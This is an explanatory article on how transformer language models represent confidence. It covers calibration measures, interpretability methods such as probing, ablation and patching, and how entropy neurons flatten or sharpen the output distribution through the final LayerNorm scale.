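# Entropy neurons, output confidence and stated confidence in transformer language models

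## Two kinds of confidence and the last steps of a transformer

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks the next one. *Output confidence* is how concentrated those probabilities are. It is high when one token has nearly all of the probability and low when many tokens share it. *Stated confidence* is the confidence a model can write down when a user asks for it, as a number such as 80% or a phrase such as "almost certain". Many papers call this verbal or verbalized confidence.

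Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of a neural network compute, have studied both kinds of confidence. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how a small group of units called entropy neurons changes output confidence. Other researchers have looked for where stated confidence arises. The two lines of work may describe different mechanisms.

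In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked a model what a hare's nest is called (the answer is a "form"). At least three quantities could count as the model's confidence here.

One measure of a model's confidence is the entropy of the next-token distribution at the point where the answer begins. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all possible next tokens, including those that lead to the same answer in different words. A model that might open with "A", "The", "It" or "Form" therefore has fairly high entropy even if all four sentences would give the same answer.

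Another measure of output confidence is the probability of the answer itself. For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. Both depend on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets and changed only the prompt before each answer. The average token probability was 0.149 when the prompt was just the question, and 0.732 when it was the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence. The choice of prompt can therefore decide the result of a study that compares stated confidence with token probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt reversed which of the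 two was better calibrated.

Stated confidence is the rating a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. Kumaran and colleagues showed the model the question together with its own earlier answer and asked it to pick one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). In other versions, the model wrote an integer from 0 to 100 or a single digit. The model produces the rating from a next-token distribution too, so it is easy to confuse stated confidence with output confidence. If the model puts 99% of its probability on the word "Unlikely", its output confidence at that step is very high, but its stated confidence in the answer is low.

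The two kinds of confidence differ in practice. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence ratings more than 90% of the time when the prompt only asks for a percentage, whether or not their answers are right. The entropy of the logits (the raw token scores behind the probabilities) separates right answers from wrong ones much better than these ratings do. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn against treating the two as interchangeable, since a model can have good token probabilities and poor ratings, or the reverse.

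### From the residual stream to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Interpretability researchers describe them in terms that come largely from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a vector, the *residual stream*, which begins as a representation of the token at that position. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The final residual stream is therefore the sum of the original representation and all the layers' results.

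A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, and each head copies information from the residual streams of earlier positions, and of the current one, into the current one. Attention is the only route by which a rating at the end of a prompt can depend on an answer several lines above it. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and consists of neurons. A neuron has a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights. The input weights determine which patterns in the residual stream make it active, and its activation $n_i$ determines how much of the output vector $w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$ it adds:

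$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i n_i\, w_{\text{out}}^{(i)} + b, \qquad n_i = \sigma\!\left(w_{\text{in}}^{(i)} \cdot x + b_i\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and the $b$ terms are constants that the model learned in training.

After the last layer the model normalizes the residual vector. The classic operation is LayerNorm:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

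LayerNorm subtracts the mean $m(x)$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation (with a tiny $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero), then multiplies each entry by a learned number in $\gamma$ and adds a learned number from $\beta$. The divisor is the *LayerNorm scale*. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) describes the same operation geometrically, as removing the part of the vector that lies along the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ and then rescaling what remains to length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Since the rescaled vector always has the same length, a layer that adds a large vector in one direction shrinks the components in all the others, and entropy neurons act through this side effect.

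Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use a simpler variant, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. RMSNorm skips the subtraction of the mean and the $\beta$ term:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

The difference matters little for the study of confidence. In the geometric analysis, the residual vectors of trained models had, on average, almost no component along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ anyway, and Stolfo and colleagues used the same procedure on a Llama model as on models with LayerNorm.

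The *unembedding matrix* $W_U$ then turns the normalized vector into logits, $z = W_U\,\text{LN}(x)$, with one score per token. In GPT-2 Small, it turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Because the operation is linear, a researcher can estimate a neuron's contribution to a token's logit by multiplying the neuron's output vector by that token's row of the matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call this direct logit attribution in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The estimate treats the LayerNorm scale as a constant, so it misses any effect a neuron has by changing that scale.

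Softmax converts the logits into probabilities. With a temperature $T$, which is 1 unless someone changes it, the probability of token $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k / T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / T}}$$

and the entropy of the distribution is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k .$$

For a vocabulary of $K$ tokens, entropy ranges from zero, when one token has all the probability, to $\ln K$, when all tokens are equally likely. The maximum for GPT-2's vocabulary is about 10.8 nats, the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

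Suppose the vocabulary contains only "form", "burrow" and "den", with logits 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy is 0.83 nats. At $T = 2$ they flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and entropy rises to 1.02, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. At $T = 0.5$ they sharpen to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and entropy falls to 0.44. "Form" remains the most probable token at all three temperatures. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three does not change them. The extra factor $e^{5/T}$ cancels from the fraction.

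Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove in general that raising the temperature of a single prediction increases its entropy and never changes the ranking of the options. They also show that temperature is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the top choice. But they dispute the common claim that a higher temperature always brings more diversity in whole generated texts, where every token alters the distributions after it.

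The LayerNorm scale resembles a temperature. With the rest of the vector held fixed, doubling the divisor halves every logit (apart from the constant contribution of $\beta$), just as doubling the temperature does. A network can therefore change its output confidence by changing the length of its residual vector.

Entropy and the probability of the top token usually move together, but they measure different things. If the top token, "form", has probability 0.6 and "burrow" has the other 0.4, entropy is 0.67 nats. If the other 0.4 is instead split among forty tokens at 0.01 each, entropy is 2.15 nats, though the probability of "form" is still 0.6. Like much of the field, Stolfo and colleagues have no precise definition of confidence, as they acknowledge, and use entropy as a rough proxy.

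### Measuring whether a confidence is any good

Any confidence score, whether it comes from token probabilities or from a written rating, can be compared with the record of right and wrong answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct:

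$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p .$$

Of 100 predictions at 0.8, then, 80 should be right.

Three measures recur in the literature. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

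The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so adding the same amount to every confidence rating leaves it unchanged. For ECE and the Brier score, lower is better.

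Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. It rates five answers at 0.9, and all five are right. It rates the other five at 0.6, and two of those are right. The gap between rating and accuracy is 0.1 in the upper bin and 0.2 in the lower one, so ECE is 0.15. Of the 21 possible pairs of a right answer and a wrong one, the right answer has the higher rating in 15 and ties in 6. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86.

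Compare a model that gives the same ten answers and writes 0.7 after every one of them.

| Ratings | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five answers, 0.6 on five | 0.15 | 0.145 | 0.86 |
| 0.7 on all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |

The constant rating is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the answers rated 0.7 are right, but it is useless for deciding which answer to check. The Brier score accounts for this because it includes resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between ratings. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) splits the score into a calibration term, minus a resolution term, plus a term for the overall uncertainty of the outcomes. The sum is 0.025 − 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.145 for the varied ratings and 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21 for the constant rating.

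A model can have a low ECE even if its ratings carry no information about particular answers. In the main experiment of Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, answered 77.4% of 7,858 trivia questions correctly, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. A script that printed "77.4%" after every answer would have had an ECE of zero. The AUROC is better evidence that Gemma's ratings carry information about particular answers, and so that their source inside the model is worth tracing.

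Another weakness of ECE is that it changes with the choice of bins. It also treats every score as the probability of being right, but a token probability may not be one. For example, a model may split its probability among several correct phrasings and look underconfident in each.

Training can also damage calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that base models, which have learned only to predict text, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They also report that further training to follow instructions and please human raters makes calibration worse, even when accuracy improves. Guo and colleagues popularized a simple fix for classifiers, which is to choose the temperature that best fits a held-out set of labelled examples. This can correct overconfident probabilities without changing any predictions.

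### Reading activations and changing them

Calibration measures describe a model's behaviour from the outside. To find out where a model's confidence comes from, researchers read or overwrite its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes). They mostly use four methods.

A *linear probe* is a simple linear model that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as whether the answer is right, from the activations at one layer and position. If the probe succeeds on new examples, those activations contain information about the property. Ferrando and colleagues state that high probe accuracy shows a correlation and gives no evidence that the model uses the information. For example, questions on obscure subjects tend to get wrong answers, and the subject of a question is surely recoverable from the residual stream, so a probe could predict errors from the subject alone even if no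 later layer did so. Kumaran and colleagues found that probes could predict both correctness and stated confidence at positions in the prompt where changing the activations had no effect on the confidence rating.

*Mean ablation* tests for use directly. It replaces an activation with its average over many texts and records what changes. For a neuron $i$ in the last layer, with average activation $\bar{n}_i$, the residual vector becomes

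$$x^{-i} = x + (\bar{n}_i - n_i)\, w_{\text{out}}^{(i)} .$$

If entropy shifts, the model's output confidence on those texts depended on how that neuron varied. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider replacing an activation with an average slightly more principled than replacing it with zero, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. A null result is harder to interpret because some networks contain backup components that become active when the usual ones fail, which makes the ablated part look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

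*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method to non-experts with the source prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the target prompt "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs both, then runs the target prompt again, replacing one activation with one from the source run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change the city. The experiment can trace only what differs between the prompts, in this case the landmark, and not what they share, such as the fact that the answer should be a place. To trace the language instead, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest taking the source activation from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

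The direction of the copy also matters. Copying an activation from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying from a corrupted run into an intact one tests whether it is necessary. If an output requires both components A and B, restoring A alone doesn't recover the output, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring A recovers the output and corrupting A does no harm. Testing only one direction can therefore miss part of a mechanism. Researchers have used patching to transfer stated confidence from one question to another, so the method does reach activations that affect stated confidence.

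*Activation steering* adds a chosen direction $u$ to the residual stream, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha u$, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. Ferrando and colleagues describe experiments in which steering against a "sentiment" direction reversed the sentiment of the text that followed. Steering shows that a direction *can* drive a behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the model ordinarily relies on that direction. This is a particular concern at large values of $\alpha$, where the altered vector may be unlike any that normal text produces. The evidence that a model uses a direction is much stronger when a probe finds it, ablation shows it to be necessary and steering along it can push the behaviour both ways than when there is only one of these results.

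### Readout or separate evaluation

Neuroscientists who study decisions have long argued over a similar problem in people and animals, and Kumaran and colleagues borrow their terms. On a *first-order* account, confidence is a readout of the signal that produced the decision, so a language model's rating would reflect the token probabilities from which the answer came. On a *second-order* account, confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the decision, which draws on partly independent signals. The model would then form another representation of how well the answer fits the question and base its rating on that.

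The accounts differ most when the model makes an error. Suppose the model gives the wrong word, "burrow", a probability of 0.95 and writes it. If the rating only reads out that probability, it must be high. If the rating comes from a separate evaluation, it can be low, and the model can flag a mistake it has just made with high output confidence. A mixture is also possible, since a separate evaluation might use token probability as one of its inputs.

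The accounts also lead to different predictions about the neurons near the output. If stated confidence is a readout of output confidence, the components that flatten or sharpen the answer's distribution should affect the rating that follows. If it comes from another representation, they could greatly change the probability of the answer "form" without changing the rating "almost certain".

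## How entropy neurons flatten or sharpen the output distribution

An entropy neuron is a neuron near the end of a transformer that changes how concentrated the next-token distribution is but barely changes how the tokens rank. Researchers noticed these neurons before anyone could explain them. They have very large output weights but seem to have almost no effect on the logits.

Katz and Belinkov (2023) first described entropy neurons in *VISIT*. They ran GPT-2 Medium on 100 factual prompts, such as "The capital of Norway is", and recorded which MLP neurons were most active. In each of the last six layers, at least one of the layer's 4,096 neurons was among the 100 most active more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally long output vectors. But when Katz and Belinkov multiplied the vectors by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens they promoted, they got distributions unusually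 close to uniform, and a neuron that pushes all tokens about equally has little effect on the prediction. They called these neurons regularization neurons and guessed that they add a roughly constant bias to the residual stream. They did not intervene on the neurons, and they measured the entropy of each neuron's own projection onto the vocabulary, not of the model's output.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found the same kind of neuron while comparing GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights during training, so a neuron should keep them only if they reduce the model's prediction error enough to make up for the penalty. The researchers therefore looked closely at neurons with large weights. Most of the largest responded mainly to the start of a text, but the neuron with the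 15th largest weights in one GPT-2 Medium model was in the last layer and had the most even effect across the logits of any neuron in the model. A last-layer neuron can affect only the output, so weight decay should have shrunk the weights of one that hardly changes the logits.

Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the neuron acted through the final LayerNorm. They fixed its activation at a series of increasing values and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. As the original neuron's activation rose, the LayerNorm scale and the entropy of the output both increased greatly, while the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. They compared the effect to raising the temperature and named the neuron an entropy neuron.

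Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron one layer earlier whose output vector points in nearly the opposite direction to the entropy neuron's (cosine −0.886). Raising its activation reduced the LayerNorm scale and lowered the entropy. They cautioned that fixing a neuron at high values shows what it can do but doesn't establish what it does on ordinary text. They also saw cases in which raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered entropy.

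### Directions that barely reach the logits

To find such neurons systematically, Stolfo and colleagues score each last-layer neuron by how unevenly its output vector affects the vocabulary. For a neuron with output vector $w_{\text{out}}$, and with $w_U^{(t)}$ as the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$, the score is

$$\text{LogitVar}(w_{\text{out}}) = \operatorname{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{w_U^{(t)} \cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\lVert w_U^{(t)}\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert}\right)$$

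The quantity in brackets is the cosine of the angle between the neuron's vector and the token's row, and LogitVar is its variance over all tokens. Dividing by the length of $w_{\text{out}}$ makes LogitVar depend on the neuron's direction but not its size. A neuron that promotes only years has a high LogitVar, while one that adds the same amount to every logit has a LogitVar near zero and no direct effect on the probabilities. On a plot of LogitVar against weight norm (the length of $w_{\text{out}}$), six neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small are outliers, with large norms and very low LogitVar.

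It is odd that such directions exist at all. The unembedding matrix has far more outputs than inputs, so it has ample room to give every direction of the residual stream its own effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues looked for exceptions in GPT-2 Small with a singular value decomposition, $W_U = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. It yields 768 mutually perpendicular directions $v_j$ in the residual stream, each with a singular value $\sigma_j$. A step of length 1 along $v_j$ changes the logits by a vector of length $\sigma_j$. For any output vector $w$, the total change is therefore given by

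$$\lVert W_U w\rVert^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\,(v_j \cdot w)^2$$

Moving along a direction whose singular value is zero changes no logit, and these directions span the null space of the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2 Small, the singular values, sorted in descending order, drop to nearly zero around index 755. The last dozen or so directions therefore form an *effective null space*, in which even a long vector has almost no direct effect on the logits. All six entropy neurons lie almost entirely within it.

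The fraction of a neuron's length that lies in this space is

$$\rho_i = \frac{\lVert V_0^{\top} w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}\rVert}$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the bottom $k$ singular directions. Stolfo and colleagues set $k$ to 12 for GPT-2 Small. A vector in a random direction would then have a $\rho$ of about $\sqrt{12/768}$, or 0.125, while a vector wholly inside the null space has a $\rho$ of 1. Low LogitVar and high $\rho$ are close to being two measurements of one property, so their agreement is weak evidence about the mechanism. What $\rho$ adds is the reason for the low LogitVar: the vector points where the unembedding matrix has almost no gain.

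The cut-off is partly a matter of judgement. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, place the start of the drop earlier and count 40 null directions in GPT-2. They count 48 of 2,048 in Pythia-1.4B and Phi-1.5, and 96 of 4,096 in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. By either count, null directions make up only a small percentage of the residual stream.

It is not yet clear why training leaves such a space. Stolfo and colleagues suspect dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training and so favors storing information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in whether training used dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout had generally lower singular values, and the gap was widest for the smallest ten or so. This fits their hypothesis, but the evidence comes from one pair of small models and concerns the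 space, not the neurons that use it. The space may also serve other purposes. Stolfo and colleagues cite earlier work that links the same bottom directions to attention sinks, the tendency of many attention heads to put most of their attention on the first token.

### From a longer vector to a flatter distribution

Let $r$ be the final residual vector after LayerNorm has subtracted its mean, and let $W$ be the unembedding matrix with LayerNorm's multipliers $\gamma$ folded in. The LayerNorm scale is then $\lVert r\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, so the logits are

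$$z = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert r\rVert}\,W r + b$$

where $b$ is the constant contribution of LayerNorm's learned offset $\beta$. Now suppose that an entropy neuron adds a vector of length $a$ in a direction $u$ inside the null space. Because $W u$ is close to zero, the product $W(r + a u)$ is almost the same as $W r$. Only the divisor changes:

$$z' - b \approx s\,(z - b), \qquad s = \frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert r + a u\rVert}$$

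If $u$ is perpendicular to $r$, the new length is $\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2 + a^2}$ by Pythagoras' theorem. The vector gets longer, so $s$ falls below 1 and all the logits shrink together. Apart from $b$, this is the same as sampling at a temperature of $1/s$.

Adding a perpendicular vector of length 7.5 to a residual vector of length 10 gives a new length of $\sqrt{100 + 56.25} = 12.5$, so $s$ is 0.8, which corresponds to a temperature of 1.25. With no offset, three tokens with logits of 5, 3 and 1 end up at 4, 2.4 and 0.8. Their order stays the same, but the probability of the top token falls from 0.87 to 0.80, and entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.58 nats.

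A single neuron can flatten the distribution for any prediction by lengthening the residual vector, which shrinks the top token's lead whichever token it is. To do this through the logits directly, the neuron would have to lower the top token's logit, and the top token differs from one text to the next.

Because the formula squares the length of the perpendicular addition, a small addition barely changes the LayerNorm scale, which may explain why these neurons have such large weights. An addition of 0.75, a tenth of the one above, lengthens the vector only from 10 to about 10.03 and shrinks the logits by 0.3% instead of 20%.

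Changing the LayerNorm scale differs from changing the temperature in three ways. The first is that the scale does not affect the offset $b$, so changing it can reorder the tokens, which a change of temperature never does. Suppose two tokens have logits of 3.0 and 2.8, and the offset contributes nothing to the first and 1 to the second. With $s = 0.8$, the first logit becomes 2.4 and the second becomes $0.8 \times 1.8 + 1 = 2.44$, so the second token now ranks higher. This does not happen in models with RMSNorm, because they have no $\beta$.

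Leakage is another source of error. The bottom singular values are small rather than zero, and no neuron lies entirely in the null space. The squared fractions of a neuron's length inside and outside that space add up to 1, so a neuron with a $\rho$ of 0.95 still has 31% of its length in directions that reach the logits. The absolute size of this remainder grows with the length of the vector.

The complication with the largest consequences is overlap with what the residual stream already contains. Other components may already have added something along $u$. If $c$ is the existing component of $r$ in that direction, the new length is

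$$\lVert r + a u\rVert = \sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2 + 2ac + a^2}$$

The table repeats the example with the same starting length, the same logits and the same addition of 7.5, for different values of $c$.

| Existing component along $u$ | Length afterwards | Scale factor $s$ | Top probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 10 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 12.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
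| +6 | 15.7 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| −6 | 8.1 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 0.31 |

In the last row, the addition cancels part of the existing vector, so the residual gets shorter, the logits grow and the distribution sharpens. The same neuron can therefore raise or lower entropy, depending on what earlier layers and other neurons have added. This would explain the opposing neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found, whose vector points against the entropy neuron's and shortens the residual. It may also explain why raising the entropy neuron's own activation sometimes reduced entropy, though they did not test this. Overlap also matters for small additions, because when $c$ is not zero the change in length is roughly proportional to $a$ instead of $a^2$. Even modest changes in activation therefore affect the scale.

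### Holding the LayerNorm scale fixed

If this account is right, an entropy neuron should lose most of its influence when LayerNorm cannot respond to it. Stolfo and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small by mean-ablating one neuron at a time and measuring the effect on the loss, the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Write $\mathcal{L}(z, x)$ for the loss from logits $z$ on text $x$, $r$ for the final residual vector, and $r^{-i}$ for the same vector after ablation of neuron $i$. The total effect of the neuron is

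$$\text{TE}(i) = \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}(W_U\,\text{LN}(r), x) - \mathcal{L}(W_U\,\text{LN}(r^{-i}), x)\bigr|\,\Bigr]$$

For the direct effect they repeated the ablation but kept the LayerNorm divisor at the value it had before:

$$\text{DE}(i) = \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}(W_U\,\text{LN}(r), x) - \mathcal{L}(W_U\,\text{LN}_{\text{fixed}}(r^{-i}), x)\bigr|\,\Bigr]$$

The absolute values matter because flattening a distribution can raise or lower the loss, and these changes could cancel in a plain average. In the example above, the loss rises by 0.07 nats if the top token is correct, but it falls by 0.33 if the second token is correct and by 0.73 if the third is.

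The experiment compared the six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons from the same model on 25,600 tokens of web text. Allowing LayerNorm to respond made no significant difference for the random neurons, whose total and direct effects were similar. The gap between the two effects was large for the entropy neurons, and in some of them the direct effect was a small fraction of the total.

Unlike the earlier experiment, in which Gurnee and colleagues forced the neuron to chosen values, this one uses the activations that ordinary text produces and isolates the route by which the neuron affects the output. Mean ablation leaves a neuron's average contribution in place, so a neuron that always added the same vector would score zero on both measures. The total effects of the entropy neurons are not zero, so their contributions must vary from token to token in ways that alter the loss, and Katz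 and Belinkov's picture of a constant bias is at best incomplete.

For each neuron, Stolfo and colleagues compute $1 - \text{DE}/\text{TE}$, the share of its effect that depends on the LayerNorm scale. If ablating a neuron changed the loss by 0.010 on average, but by only 0.002 with the scale held fixed, the share would be 80%. In GPT-2 Small, the neurons with the highest $\rho$ also had the largest shares. This is better evidence than the match between $\rho$ and LogitVar, because the share comes from running the model, while $\rho$ comes from the weights alone.

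The share doesn't measure whether the top token stays the same. To measure this, Stolfo and colleagues ablated last-layer neurons in LLaMA2 7B over 4,000 tokens and recorded the change in entropy and how often the top token changed. They found a group of neurons that strongly affected entropy but had very little effect on the top token. These neurons depended most on the normalization.

### Which models have them

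Stolfo and colleagues repeated the analysis in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B. Every model had a group of last-layer neurons that lie mostly in the effective null space. The LayerNorm scale explained about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. In those two families, most of the effect reaches the logits directly, so the neurons act partly through the normalization and partly like ordinary neurons. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and training settings may be the reason, but they tested this only in the dropout comparison.

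Later studies report entropy neurons in more models, though they do not all measure the same thing. Tighidet and colleagues found neurons with low LogitVar and high $\rho$ in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B. These made up at most about 0.2% of the neurons in the last layer, with 12 of 8,192 in Phi-1.5.

In Llama-3-8B, however, these neurons had smaller weights than the others in their layer, which fits poorly with the original description of entropy neurons as having large weights. The mechanism could still work, because a neuron's output vector is multiplied by its activation, so a strong activation can make up for small weights. But the weights alone are not enough to determine whether the Llama-3 neurons change the LayerNorm scale much. Tighidet and colleagues ablated the neurons to study how models choose between a statement in the prompt and knowledge from training, and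 did not measure entropy. For Llama-3-8B, their evidence shows that the neurons have the right geometry and affect behaviour, but not that they regulate output confidence.

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct replication in *INTRYGUE*, which studies models that answer questions from a supplied passage. In three models, they mean-ablated the 30 last-layer neurons with the lowest LogitVar. The entropy of the generated answers fell consistently. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer, a demanding control because it removes more neurons, left the entropy almost unchanged. The result supports the claim that the low-LogitVar neurons together normally flatten the output, and does so on a task much closer to everyday use than predicting web text. However, they chose the neurons by LogitVar alone, without requiring large weights or a high $\rho$, and did not hold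 the normalization fixed. The ablation therefore confirms the effect on entropy but does not show how the neurons produce it.

Entropy neurons also remain after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) identified them as the ten neurons with the lowest LogitVar among the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights. Base models and their post-trained versions had many of these neurons in common, and the shared neurons had very similar weight statistics. This comparison is not enough to support the study's conclusion that entropy neurons cannot explain why post-trained models differ from base models in confidence. Similar output weights show that the neurons can have the same effect in both models, but the size of that effect depends on how strongly they activate, which post-training can change through any earlier layer. Comparing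 the neurons' activations, or the effects of ablating them, before and after post-training would test the conclusion.

Researchers have no agreed threshold for what counts as an entropy neuron. Some studies require a large weight norm and others do not, and the number of neurons selected ranges from three to 30 per model. Claims that a model has entropy neurons are therefore easier to compare when the studies include an ablation.

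### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Holding the divisor fixed for a single computation puts a model into a state that did not occur in training. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) instead trained versions of GPT-2 to run without LayerNorm's division. They replaced each residual vector's standard deviation with a constant, the average standard deviation over a batch of text, which makes the operation linear. Removing every LayerNorm at once ruins the model, so they removed them one by one and continued training in between. They removed the final LayerNorm, which entropy neurons act through, last. They also added a term to the training objective that kept the lengths of the residual vectors similar across positions.

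The resulting models predict text nearly as well as before. After 500 training steps, GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm had a loss of 2.76 on held-out web text, compared with 2.74 for a control model that had the same amount of extra training but kept its LayerNorms. The control is important because further training alone could alter entropy neurons.

Baroni and colleagues ranked last-layer neurons by the ratio of weight norm to LogitVar. The same three neurons ranked highest in the original GPT-2 Medium, the control and the version without LayerNorm. The effective null space was nearly the same size in the control and the version without LayerNorm, and slightly smaller in both than in the original. Removing LayerNorm thus preserved the weight properties that define these neurons and took away only the operation through which they are supposed to work.

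They then mean-ablated the three neurons together, over 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. In the original model, entropy fell by more than 3%, while the loss changed by about 0.1%. The control showed the same pattern, but weaker. In the model without LayerNorm, neither quantity changed measurably. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the neurons one at a time, the effect on the loss was likewise clear in the original model and almost absent in the version without LayerNorm, for both GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium.

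This result was partly inevitable, because a vector in the null space cannot affect the logits if everything after it is linear. But leakage outside the null space could have had a noticeable effect, and the three large neurons that had lost their function could have acquired another during the additional training. Neither happened. Together with the mediation test, this is strong evidence that the neurons in GPT-2 Small and Medium regulate confidence almost entirely through LayerNorm. Nobody has run the equivalent test on Pythia or Gemma, where the direct route accounts for more of the effect.

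Baroni and colleagues read the gap between 3% and 0.1% as a sign that the neurons adjust confidence without changing the predictions. Part of this gap would appear with any small change of temperature in a well-calibrated model. If the probabilities match how often each token occurs, the average loss is at its minimum, so scaling the logits slightly barely changes it. Suppose the three tokens of the earlier example occur with frequencies of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Shrinking the logits by a fifth raises entropy by 0.14 nats but the average loss by only 0.015. The count of changed first choices in LLaMA2 7B is more direct evidence that the neurons preserve the ranking of tokens.

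In GPT-2 Medium the average entropy is 2.86 nats, so the 3% effect of the top three neurons combined is less than a tenth of a nat. These are averages over ordinary text, and the effect can be much larger in particular contexts, such as repeated passages. Still, a model without the mechanism predicts text almost as well as one with it, so entropy neurons seem to refine the output distribution rather than being essential to language modelling.

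Direct logit attribution, which treats the LayerNorm scale as a constant, estimated the effects of attention heads in the original GPT-2 Small with an average error of 49%. In the version without LayerNorm the error was zero, as the mathematics requires. Many kinds of components change the LayerNorm scale to some degree, and entropy neurons are the extreme case because changing it is nearly their only effect.

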